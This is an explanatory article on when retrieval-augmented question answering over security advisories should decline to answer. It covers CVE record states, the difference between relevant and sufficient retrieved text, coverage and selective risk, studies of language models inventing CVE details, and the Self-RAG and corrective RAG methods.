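# When retrieval-augmented generation should refuse: judging whether retrieved facts suffice in security advisory question answering

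## Security advisories, retrieval and the choice to refuse

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents from a collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. RAG suits subjects such as software vulnerabilities, where the facts are too new or too obscure for a model to have learned them in training. For example, a server administrator may want to know which release of a library fixes a certain flaw. The answer is usually in a security advisory, a published notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and the remedy.

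The weakness of retrieval-augmented generation is that the program nearly always fetches something, and a fluent model can write an answer from whatever it gets. If the fetched advisory concerns a different flaw, the user may install the wrong release and believe the server is safe. The system can instead refuse, which here means declining to answer for lack of evidence, not because the request seems harmful. A system that refuses too readily is not much use either, so its value depends largely on how well it judges whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question.

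### What advisories contain and who publishes them

Vendors write most security advisories, about their own products, and independent researchers and security organisations write some. *From Chaos to Consistency* (Wunder, Aurich and Benenson, 2024) describes the usual order as a list of affected products, then details of the vulnerability, then a recommended action. The level of detail and the quality of the writing vary a lot between issuers, and essential information is sometimes missing. The Common Security Advisory Framework is a standard machine-readable format, but many of its fields are optional, so a valid file may lack the fact a reader needs.

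The CVE identifier, a public catalogue number in the form CVE-year-number, links these scattered notices. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a voluntary international programme that authorises other organisations, called "numbering authorities", to assign the numbers and publish a record for each. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give examples of these authorities, including software suppliers, open-source projects, national response teams and companies that pay rewards for bug reports.

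The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* require a CVE record to identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, state the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. They only recommend that a record identify the fixed versions, so a record can meet every requirement and still lack the answer to "which version fixes this?"

Two large databases build on the CVE records. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies them and adds severity scores, weakness categories and standardised product names. It does not add these to every record. The NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page lists a "Not Scheduled" status for records that fall outside its declared scope or that it has not prioritised. The code-hosting company GitHub runs the GitHub Advisory Database, which draws on the NVD, reports made through GitHub and databases for particular programming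 languages. GitHub reviews advisories for packages from the registries it supports, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python. Its vulnerability advisories are meant to give the range of affected versions and the earliest fixed one. GitHub imports other entries automatically from the NVD and does not check them for validity or completeness.

The size of such a collection depends on which entries are counted. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, downloaded every reviewed GitHub advisory on 23 September 2026 and got 35,774. An earlier study they cite covered 288,604 GitHub advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which only 23,563, about 8%, were reviewed. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, reports that the CVE list had passed 300,000 entries by October 2026. An assistant built only on reviewed advisories has cleaner text to work from but leaves out most of the catalogue.

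All of these collections are also growing fast. The reviewed GitHub advisories include 10,492 from the first nine months of 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. That is an average of more than 300 a day, so a month-old copy of the list lacks about 9,500 records.

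### Why a missing record proves little

A CVE record is in one of three states. "Reserved" means a numbering authority or a researcher holds the number but nobody has published the details. "Published" means the details are public. "Rejected" means the programme does not accept the record, perhaps because it duplicates another or its requester withdrew it. *CVE Current States* (Coffin, 2017), a message to the programme's board, added "unassigned" for a number that nobody has ever allocated or reserved.

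The rejected number is the easiest of these for a question-answering system to handle. Its record stays on the list so that people can see it is invalid, and it usually gives the reason. A system that retrieves the record can use it to correct the user, whereas no text exists anywhere for an unassigned number.

A real vulnerability can also have no text in a given collection. The NVD leaves reserved records out of its dataset, but a reserved number is sometimes already in public use, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* page calls "Reserved but Public". Numbering authorities must publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing a number they assigned, but this does not always happen. According to Jericho (2021) in *The Rundown*, one cause was that researchers who got a number directly from MITRE, which runs the programme, did not always notify MITRE when they went public, and MITRE had largely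 stopped watching public sources itself.

Some vulnerabilities never get a CVE number, or get one late. According to *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026), the commercial database VulnDB covers more than 116,000 vulnerabilities without one. GitHub gives every advisory its own identifier, which begins with GHSA, and for some time many of its advisories had no CVE number. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) describes a GitHub campaign to assign CVE numbers to these older advisories, which helped raise GitHub's output from 785 CVE records in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. An assistant using last year's copy of the advisories could therefore have the right one but fail to find it by the CVE number the user typed.

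The database also lacks records that appeared after its last update and records for products outside its scope, so a CVE's absence from it is far from proof that the CVE does not exist. A lookup in the full, current CVE list gives much better evidence, but many assistants search only their own copy. In 2017, at least, the full list returned an error for an unassigned number and a placeholder page for a reserved one.

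### From question to answer

A basic RAG system splits its documents in advance into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A short advisory may fit in one passage, but a long vendor bulletin that covers thirty flaws will not, and a careless split can separate a CVE identifier from the software version that fixes the flaw. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

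When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q. The system compares q with the vector d of every passage, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

It sorts the passages by this score and keeps the best k, where k is a number the developer chose, say five. It pastes them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The language model then writes the answer.

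This procedure has no way to return "no match", because it always selects the five highest-ranked advisories. If a user asks an advisory database how long to boil an egg, the search returns the five advisories whose vectors are closest to the question and passes them on just as it would five relevant ones. A developer can add a minimum score, which will probably exclude the results for that question. It is much less likely to exclude results for a question that names a real product and uses common vulnerability terms, because such a question resembles many of the stored passages.

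### Relevant but insufficient

Suppose a user asks: "Which Electron release fixes CVE-1900-48630, the heap overflow in its image decoder?" Electron is a real framework for building desktop applications. The identifier is invented. (The CVE programme sets aside the prefix CVE-1900- for examples; a number that a user had misremembered would carry a more believable year.)

The database holds genuine Electron advisories. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026), a paper on planning software upgrades, lists two: one about an out-of-bounds write in libwebp, an image library, and one about a heap overflow in libvpx, a video library. Both would plausibly come near the top of the search. They are relevant because they concern the subject of the question, Electron and a memory error in code that handles media. But they are not sufficient to answer it, because neither contains CVE-1900-48630.

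The model now has a question whose answer is a release number and passages that contain release numbers, so it could easily copy the wrong one. Its answer would cite a real advisory and give a real version of Electron, and a user who followed the citation would find a document that looks right. Researchers have also asked ChatGPT about invented CVE numbers without giving it any documents, but in that case the user has no genuine source that could make a wrong answer seem correct.

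The same passages would be sufficient for a different question. For example, the first advisory answers "Which Electron release fixes the libwebp flaw?" A similarity score measures relevance fairly well, since relevance is mostly a matter of topic. But sufficiency depends on the exact fact requested, so the same passages can be enough to answer one question and not another, even when the two questions have nearly the same vector.

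Retrieved facts can also be insufficient when the vulnerability identifier is real. Of the 1,046 vulnerability records that Omondi collected for JavaScript packages, 109 had no known fix. A user who asks which version repairs one of those will get the correct document, but it won't contain a version number. The best reply is a partial answer with the advisory's other details and a note that it lists no fixed version.

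One precaution that takes little computation is to search for the exact identifier. The program picks out any string in the question that has the form of a CVE or GHSA number and checks whether a retrieved passage contains it. GHSA identifiers use a restricted set of characters, and GitHub publishes a pattern for matching them, so the program can reject some invented ones by their form alone. CVE numbers have no check digit, so an invented one looks like any other. The search would catch the Electron question, but it doesn't help when a user describes an imaginary flaw in words or asks about one of the 109 records without a fix.

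### Three kinds of question to refuse

An out-of-domain question is about a subject the collection does not cover, like the egg. A good refusal names what the collection does cover, so that the user looks elsewhere instead of rephrasing the question.

A fabricated question refers to an item that does not exist, such as CVE-1900-48630. The user may have mistyped a digit or copied the number from an unreliable source, quite possibly another language model. The refusal should therefore repeat the identifier and state that no record matches it. It may also offer the libwebp advisory if it makes clear that this is a different vulnerability.

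An uncovered question is about a real item that is missing from the collection. The user then needs to know which sources the collection draws on, when it was last updated, and where to look next, such as the CVE list or the vendor's site.

A system that searches only its own collection cannot distinguish a fabricated CVE identifier from a real one that its collection doesn't cover, because it finds no matching record in either case. Declaring a real vulnerability nonexistent is the worse mistake, because the user may leave a server unpatched, whereas treating an invented number as possibly real leads only to a minute of fruitless searching. Unless the system has checked the current CVE list, it is safer to report that the collection, as of a stated date, has no record under this number, and that the number may be wrong, reserved or too recent.

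### Counting the outcomes

Whatever the kind of question, the system either answers or refuses, and the retrieved text either suffices or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Retrieved text is sufficient | Retrieved text is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **System answers** | Right answer (or a wrong one, if the model misreads the text) | Wrong answer |
| **System refuses** | False refusal | Right refusal |

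A true answer counts as wrong here if the retrieved text doesn't support it, because the user can't tell it from a guess. A refusal counts as right even if the collection contains the answer in a passage that the search missed. In that case the search failed, and a second search might find the passage.

Write R for the number of right answers, W for wrong answers, C for right (correct) refusals and F for false refusals. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong or unsupported:

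coverage = (R + W) / (R + W + C + F)

selective risk = W / (R + W)

In a made-up example, two systems receive the same 100 questions, with sufficient text retrieved for 70 of them. The first never refuses and gives 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 34%. The second can refuse. It gives 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and refuses 35 questions, 27 rightly and 8 falsely. Its coverage is 65% and its selective risk is 5/65, or about 8%, but it withholds six right answers that the first system gave. Most systems that can refuse do so when some score falls below a confidence threshold, and moving the threshold trades coverage against selective risk.

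Neither coverage nor selective risk is enough by itself. A system that refuses every question makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined (0/0). Full coverage is not the goal either, because 30 of the 100 questions should be refused. Both figures also depend on the mix of questions. If those 30 are removed from the test, the same second system answers 62 of the remaining 70 and gets 2 wrong, so its coverage rises to 89% and its selective risk falls to 3%. A low error rate on a test of only answerable questions is therefore weak evidence about how a system will treat an invented CVE number.

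## An invented CVE number, with no document and with the wrong one

A model given a CVE identifier and no documents can rely only on its training. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT under this condition between April and June 2024. Their results give a baseline for how a question-answering system performs when its search finds nothing useful.

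### One hundred real numbers and one hundred fakes

The researchers drew 100 real CVE identifiers at random from GitHub's advisories. They used a Python script to generate another 100 in the same format, such as CVE-2016-13580, and discarded any that the NVD contained. This filter could miss some real identifiers because the NVD omits reserved numbers. Even the CVE programme's own lookup service has gaps. *Never Emitted* (2026), a study of GitHub's vulnerability records, lists six CVE numbers that appear in reviewed GitHub advisories but that the service could not find. A few of the "fake" numbers may therefore have been reserved or assigned, though probably too few to matter here.

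The researchers entered each number by hand, using the same prompt each time. They asked ChatGPT for the title, the affected product and version, the severity, the weakness category, the publication date and a description, and told it to return nothing else. This wording presupposes that the vulnerability exists, and a model that follows the instructions can't report that it doesn't recognise the number.

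One evaluator then labelled each advisory "reliable" if somebody might believe it was real, or "unreliable" if it contained an inconsistency, such as a publication year that did not match the year in the identifier. The evaluator labelled ChatGPT's advisories "reliable" for 96 of the real CVE numbers and 97 of the fake ones.

The evaluator also compared the descriptions of the 100 real vulnerabilities with the originals on a five-step scale from "totally different" to "similar". Ninety-five were totally different, three quite different and two somewhat different.

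"Reliable" is a misleading name for the first label, which measures only whether a text looks like an advisory. If 96 of the 100 advisories looked plausible and 95 bore no relation to the original, at least 91 must have been both. Advisories follow a fairly standard pattern that a model can reproduce without knowing any of the facts, so a reader who judges by appearance will rarely notice that one is wrong.

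The researchers also asked ChatGPT directly whether each fake number was real or fake. It identified none of the 100 as fake. If the fakes are a fair sample, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The paper doesn't report the same test on real numbers, so the result doesn't show how well ChatGPT can tell real numbers from fake ones. Abdullah and colleagues cautiously interpret it as a failure to signal uncertainty.

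### From the description back to the number

In a reverse test, ChatGPT received the text of an advisory and had to name the CVE. It got 94 of the 100 genuine GitHub advisories right, which is surprising because it could not describe the same vulnerabilities from their numbers. A long, distinctive text gives a model more to work with than a bare number, but ChatGPT may simply have copied the answer. The sample record in the paper has the CVE number on its first line, and the paper does not mention removing it before this test.

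The reverse test should have masked the CVE numbers, as *HackerSignal* (2026), a benchmark for matching security texts to CVE records, did with 1,964 hacker forum posts. Search models then had to find the record each post cited among 340,536 NVD descriptions. The best model scored 0.078 on a scale where 1 means the right record always came first, while the score for queries from structured sources was 0.711. Forum posts rarely repeat the wording of an advisory, so these scores don't predict how ChatGPT would do, but its 94% is weak evidence of recall until someone repeats the test with the numbers masked.

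ChatGPT did much worse with the advisories it had written itself. Given the 100 it had produced for real CVE numbers, it returned the original number only once. Given the 100 for fake numbers, 10 of its answers named a CVE that exists. Those 10 are arguably more dangerous than the other 90, because a user who looks up the number will find a genuine record.

### What a test of one product can show

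Abdullah and colleagues showed that ChatGPT readily invented advisories under one prompt. They do not name the version, and ChatGPT offered several models during those months. They also found its responses highly sensitive to phrasing, so a prompt that allowed "no such record" as an answer might have produced a different rate. The test did not measure how often other models fail, or how ChatGPT would have responded with access to a CVE lookup.

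Invented advisories also appear outside chatbot answers. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about several dozen suspicious CVEs, many of them for the database engine SQLite. Some had already appeared on the official CVE site. The security company JFrog analysed a number of the SQLite reports and found that they cited code that did not exist in the listed versions, or logic unrelated to the claimed flaw. It concluded that a language model had probably written them. According to The Next Web, no step in the process now requires anyone to reproduce a bug. An assistant that copied the CVE list while these entries were on it could therefore have retrieved a matching record for a flaw that never existed.

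### Newer models and invented names

Models have changed a great deal since spring 2024, but tests of newer ones on fake CVE numbers are hard to find. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes to examine GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and several open models for errors including fabricated CVEs, but it is a project plan with no results. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of invented items.

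In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Some prompts asked whether the item existed, while others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. A second model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and those that didn't counted as hallucinations.

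These are the hallucination rates for a selection of models on invented terms:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Most of these models did well on the direct question, unlike ChatGPT in 2024, but much worse when the prompt took the term for granted. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on about 29% of prompts in both columns for invented names of events, places and creative works. Users of an advisory database usually ask which version fixes a CVE and rarely ask whether it exists. Asking for the fix takes the CVE for granted, and the models invented more answers to questions of that kind.

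Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. Jung and Gonen also read 64 refusals and found false statements about related subjects in 11 of them.

HZI's *Score Calculation*, a page from a German infection research centre, reports more encouraging results for the strongest models. The centre tested 57 models on 200 invented two-part species names. Frontier models gave moderate or extensive false information on at most 0.5% of prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65%. So a current frontier model may well handle fake CVE numbers better than ChatGPT did.

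However, I would not apply these rates to CVE numbers because, unlike an odd phrase or an unfamiliar Latin name, a number gives no clue that it is invented. Jung and Gonen also found that models' refusal rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with their refusal rates for rare real items, but only 0.322 with those for common items. Most CVEs are probably rare in training text, so a model that relies on memory to reject invented numbers would probably reject many real ones too.

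Access to documents should help. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to describe an invented item, probably because the search returns no matches. A basic vector search doesn't give an advisory assistant that signal, and models still make many errors even with web search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

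### Giving models the wrong record

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, examined what happens when the search returns a genuine record for a different vulnerability. They had seen this with ChatGPT's web search, where a query for the non-existent CVE-2027-30066 tended to return records from other years that also ended in 30066.

They chose 500 real CVEs of high or critical severity, 50 for each year from 2016 to 2025, and asked three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B) how an attacker could exploit each one. Each question came with the correct NVD description, a general definition of "CVE", another vulnerability's description or no text.

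In one example, Gemma's answer about CVE-2024-5756 changed with the document it was given. The real flaw allows SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database query, through an email plugin for WordPress. With no document, Gemma described a remote attack on VMware ESXi, a different product. With the wrong record, it described a missing security check in a WordPress plugin called Digital Publications and presented this as CVE-2024-5756. It named the right plugin and flaw only when given the correct description.

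To measure such effects across all 500 CVEs, Fayyazi and colleagues estimate how much of each answer comes from the question, the retrieved text and the model's memory. Their method uses the vector that represents each token before the model's first processing layer. A vector is linearly dependent on a set of others if some weighted sum of them produces it. For each token in the answer, the method asks:

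1. Is its vector independent of the vectors in the question?
2. Is it still independent once the vectors of the retrieved text join the set?

A token that is independent both times counts as memory. One that is independent at first but becomes dependent counts as retrieved text, and one that is dependent both times counts as the question. The fourth combination cannot occur, because adding vectors to a set never makes a dependent vector independent. For an answer of L tokens:

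retrieved share = (tokens independent at step 1 and dependent at step 2) / L

The memory and question shares are calculated the same way. In an answer about CVE-2025-30066, 61% of the tokens counted as retrieved text, 26% as memory and 13% as the question. For some comparisons, the researchers also drop common words such as "the", and tokens that the retrieved text did not make more probable.

The method works on these early vectors because nearly all tokens become independent in later layers. Using early vectors makes it cruder than the word "attribution" suggests. The three models add information about word order inside their later layers, so a token's early vector is the same wherever it appears. Vectors for different tokens are also nearly always independent in a short text. The retrieved share is therefore probably close to a count of the answer's tokens that occur in the retrieved text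 but not in the question. The method counts whatever remains as "memory", whether the model recalled it or made it up.

Even so, the measure suits the wrong-record test, because a model that noticed the mismatch could refuse or answer from memory, and either response would contain fewer words from the record. Fayyazi and colleagues found no such drop. The measure's distributions for right and wrong records overlapped strongly for both old and new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the models used whichever record they received without checking that it matched the question.

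The models had little chance to detect a wrong record, though. They saw only the NVD's description, and the one printed for CVE-2024-5756 does not contain its CVE number, so a model would have had to recall the right record. The experiment shows that models rely on an unlabelled record, but it does not test whether they would detect a different CVE number printed in the text. The prompt also did not offer the option to refuse, and the result compares distributions rather than counting wrong answers.

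The paper's headline accuracy of over 95% for the larger models comes from an easier task that did not include wrong records. In that task, a threshold of about 13% on the retrieved share separates answers generated with the correct description from those generated with the general definition or nothing. Wrong records produce nearly the same retrieved share as right ones, so the threshold would probably accept most of them.

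### Checking that the record matches

Abdullah and colleagues used different models and questions from Fayyazi and colleagues, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. But one model made both errors when asked about CVE-2024-5756. It invented a vulnerability when it had no document, and attributed a real vulnerability to the wrong number when it had the wrong document. Adding documents replaces the first error with the second unless something checks that the document matches the CVE number.

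A developer can start by keeping the CVE identifier attached to every passage, because splitting a description from its number recreates the conditions of the wrong-record test. Ranking passages with the right number higher also helps. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) does this by adding a bonus of 1.0 to their search score. But the bonus only changes the ranking. When the number is invented, no document gets the bonus, and the other passages can still reach the model.

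*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a study of vulnerability timelines, applies a stricter rule. It uses a linked record in its calculations only if the record itself states that it describes the requested vulnerability, for example through its own identifier or a listed alias. The study does this because vulnerability databases link records for many reasons, and some links carry the label "not equal". When one advisory in the Common Security Advisory Framework covers several vulnerabilities, the study takes dates only from the entry for the requested one. A question-answering system could apply the same rule before passing any text to the model, and refuse if no record qualifies.

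Such a rule needs a good list of aliases, or it will cause false refusals. *HackerSignal* found that searches failed when a query used an informal name such as Log4Shell and the NVD entry used only the formal identifier. The system should also check the record's status. Open WebUI's *AI summaries of rejected CVEs* warns that a generated summary of a CVE can keep recommending an upgrade after the programme has rejected that CVE.

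## Self-RAG and a corrective loop: systems that check what they retrieved

An identifier check helps only when the question contains an identifier. In self-reflective RAG, which is more general, a language model assesses the retrieved passages, or its own draft, before the system answers. The name comes from the method in *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which builds on two small open models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. Researchers still use the smaller version as a baseline, for example in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a study of retrieval for little-known facts. Developers have also adapted the idea to vulnerability databases.

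### Four labels inside the text

Self-RAG adds a few extra tokens to the model's vocabulary. The model writes these "reflection tokens" in the middle of its ordinary text, as labels on what it has just read or written. There are four types:

| Label | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether retrieved text would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
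| Relevance | Whether a passage provides useful information for the request | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the statements in the answer | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the whole reply is helpful and informative | 1 to 5 |

The model produces an answer one sentence at a time:

1. It predicts the retrieval label from the question and the text so far.
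2. If the label is "yes", a search fetches several passages, five by default.
3. For each passage separately, the model writes a relevance label, a candidate sentence and a support label. It adds a usefulness label at the end of the reply.
4. The program scores the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from there. At the end it returns the version with the highest score.

None of the four labels measures sufficiency, which later systems use a dedicated judge to assess. The relevance label comes closest, but a relevant passage can still be insufficient. The support label compares the passage with the answer, so a sentence can be labeled as supported even if it answers a different question. The usefulness label doesn't measure sufficiency either, because Asai and colleagues define it as independent of whether the reply is true.

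### How the model learns to label

Because labelling a large training set by hand would have cost too much, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label several thousand examples for each type of judgment. They checked 20 of its labels per type and agreed with 95% for retrieval, 95% for relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness.

They then trained a second model, the critic, to imitate GPT-4. On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4's label 93.8% of the time for retrieval and 93.5% for support, but only 73.5% for usefulness and 80.2% for relevance, which is the label closest to sufficiency.

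The critic added labels to 145,619 existing pairs of requests and answers, and the final model learned to reproduce the labelled text. Where the critic had labelled a pair as needing retrieval, the researchers looked for a passage that was relevant and at least partly supported the existing answer. If they found none, they picked a passage at random, kept its unfavourable labels and left the answer unchanged.

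One Self-RAG training example asks for a situation where a manager has to delegate tasks. The answer describes planning an event, but one of the inserted passages is about software design workshops. The critic labelled that passage irrelevant, and the answer's next sentence goes on to discuss the event's graphic designer. The model learns from examples like this to write "irrelevant" and keep answering. The procedure for creating these examples never replaces an unsupported answer with a refusal.

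### Scoring the candidates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the labels. Self-RAG uses these probabilities to score each candidate sentence y, written from passage d in reply to request x:

score = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + 1.0 × s_rel + 1.0 × s_sup + 0.5 × s_use

The first term is the probability the model gives to the sentence itself. The other three come from the labels:

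s_rel = p(relevant) / [p(relevant) + p(irrelevant)]

s_sup = [p(fully) + 0.5 × p(partially)] / [p(fully) + p(partially) + p(not at all)]

s_use = [−p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0.5 × p(4) + p(5)] / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

The weights 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 are defaults that a developer can change without retraining. Asai and colleagues found that a higher weight on support made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

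The score only ranks the candidates against each other, and the method sets no minimum that the top candidate has to reach. Suppose someone asks an advisory database how long to boil an egg, and the model writes one candidate from each of two advisories. With made-up numbers, the first has a sentence probability of 0.5, s_rel = 0.05, s_sup = 0.10 and s_use = 0.6, which gives 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.95. The second scores 0.67. Both scores are poor, since the maximum is 3.5, but the user still receives the first candidate.

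### What the threshold controls

Self-RAG does have a threshold, written δ, but it applies to the retrieval label. The system searches when

p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] > δ

Self-RAG searches for new passages only when its predicted need for them exceeds a threshold, δ. Otherwise it writes the next sentence without them. A higher δ therefore means fewer searches and more answers from memory, which is nearly the opposite of refusing. The paper set δ to 0.2 by default for most tests and to 0 where the answers needed citations. Raising it reduced accuracy only a little on a set of public health claims but more on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. Questions about CVEs are probably more like PopQA, so an advisory assistant should keep δ at or near zero.

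The closest thing to a refusal in the paper is an optional filter that discards any candidate with the label "no support". If the filter discarded every candidate, a developer could make the system refuse, but Asai and colleagues do not describe this step. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the banker Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, although according to the passage he stepped down in 2015. The model labelled this sentence contradictory, but it stayed in the output.

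The filter also depends on correct labels. When asked who wrote a book called *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It labelled the passage relevant and the answer fully supported. A human evaluator marked both labels as wrong because the passage was about a different book with a similar title. An advisory for a neighbouring CVE could cause the same mistake, and no rule based on these labels would catch it.

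Self-RAG achieved its main aim of keeping answers closer to the retrieved text. On two sets of trivia questions, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, the 7B version's citation precision was 66.9%, versus 5.0% for a Llama 2 model trained on the same requests and answers without labels or passages. But accuracy on the trivia questions depended only on whether the reply contained the right answer, so a refusal scored no higher than a wrong guess.

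### Self-RAG on questions its documents could not answer

A year later, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, tested the released Self-RAG models on a mix of questions they should answer and questions they should refuse. They gave each model five retrieved documents per question and counted a question as answerable if the documents supported at least one claim in the reference answer, which is a lenient standard. Of the 948 ASQA questions, 610 were answerable and 338 were not.

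Both Self-RAG models answered all 948 questions when the prompt told them to apologise and decline if the documents held no answer. With an ordinary prompt, the 7B model refused 19 questions, 8 of which were among the 338 unanswerable ones. The 13B model refused 22, of which 13 were unanswerable. If every answer to an unanswerable question counts as unsupported, the selective risk (the share of given answers that are unsupported) was at least 35% in all four runs.

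Oddly, the prompt that asked for refusals produced fewer of them, perhaps partly because of how Song and colleagues counted. With that prompt, they searched the replies for the set apology, so they would have missed refusals worded differently. With the ordinary prompt, they had GPT-4o decide whether a reply was a refusal. The figures of about 98% are therefore safer to rely on.

Self-RAG did not answer everything on the other two test sets. QAMPARI asks for lists of entities, and ELI5 takes its questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. These are the results with the refusal prompt:

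| Test set | Answerable from the documents | Self-RAG 7B answered | Self-RAG 13B answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 100% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 96.0% | 72.7% |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 73.5% | 22.1% |

The 13B model mostly answered unanswerable questions on ELI5, although the share it answered (22.1%) was close to the share that were answerable (20.7%). The published scores imply that only 75 of the 221 questions it answered were answerable, and that it refused 132 it could have answered. Its selective risk was therefore at least 66%, even though it refused more than three quarters of the questions. So a prompt can make Self-RAG refuse, but its refusal rate varies greatly between test sets and is a poor guide to whether the documents suffice.

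Song and colleagues also trained models on 19,000 pairs of replies, each with one good reply and one bad one. Where the documents did not suffice, the good reply was a refusal. A Llama 2 7B model trained this way answered 65.3% of the ASQA questions. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the training set, the same model answered 100%, as did a Llama 3 8B model. Self-RAG's training had added no refusals either, but this comparison is better evidence than the Self-RAG result alone because it changes only the training examples.

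Training models on refusals did not make their refusals accurate. The 7B model refused only 187 of the 338 unanswerable ASQA questions, and it also refused 142 of the 610 answerable ones.

A developer can more directly write the refusal into the program. Self-RAG, for example, could be made to refuse when no candidate's s_sup exceeds some minimum. Song and colleagues judged refusals by the text of the replies and did not report the labels, so their test does not show how well such a rule would work. Self-RAG may have labelled many of the passages irrelevant and then answered from them anyway. Without either a rule or training examples that lead to a refusal, a low assessment does not reliably affect whether the user gets an answer.

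### A verdict on the retrieved documents

Corrective RAG, which Yan, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts on a bad assessment of what it retrieved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as using a separate evaluator to grade each retrieved document "correct", "ambiguous" or "incorrect". If some documents are correct, the system removes their irrelevant sentences and answers from what remains. If none are, it searches the web instead and then writes an answer.

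The web search is a good idea when the database doesn't cover a question, because the vendor's site may have the missing advisory. It is much less useful when the question is about an invented CVE, because no page describes it and the search can return more near matches, as Fayyazi and colleagues saw with ChatGPT. Grading the web results too, and refusing if they also fail, would deal with both cases.

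### A corrective loop at a scientific facility

*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes APS-RAG, an assistant for staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It answers questions from logbooks, technical documents, maintenance requests and chat messages. Like a security advisory assistant, it has to search terse records full of exact identifiers. It combines vector search with keyword search, which is better at matching identifiers. It can also consult a knowledge graph, a database of named things, such as components and faults, and the links between them.

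In its slower "Thinking" mode, APS-RAG drafts an answer and then scores the draft:

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n

Here ρ is the relevance of the retrieved evidence, g is how well the evidence grounds the draft, and c is the draft's completeness. The last term subtracts 0.05 for each of the n named entities in the draft that the system cannot verify in the knowledge graph. Sainju and colleagues set these weights by hand, based on their experience running the system.

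The system searches again if s is below 0.4, if less than half of the retrieved evidence passes its check, or if three or more entities remain unverified. It rewords the question more broadly, changes the search method and tries up to two more times. It then returns the best draft it has, with a minimum confidence value attached. Sainju and colleagues describe no branch where the loop ends in a refusal.

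GPT-5.4, which writes the drafts, can still decline in its own words. When a user asked why the facility had lost its electron beam, its answer was that the records did not support blaming one type of device. The loop does not guarantee this caution.

### One unverifiable name

Suppose an advisory assistant uses the same formula, with a list of known CVE numbers in place of the knowledge graph. For the earlier question about the invented CVE-1900-48630, it retrieves a genuine Electron advisory and drafts an answer stating that CVE-1900-48630 is fixed in the release named in that advisory.

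The evidence is about Electron and memory errors, the release number does appear in it, and the draft gives the user a complete answer. A lenient scorer might therefore set ρ, g and c all to 0.9. With one unverifiable name, the score is

s = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.85

This is more than twice the 0.4 threshold, and one unverified entity is too few to trigger a search by itself. So the draft passes, even though the one name that failed the check is the subject of the question.

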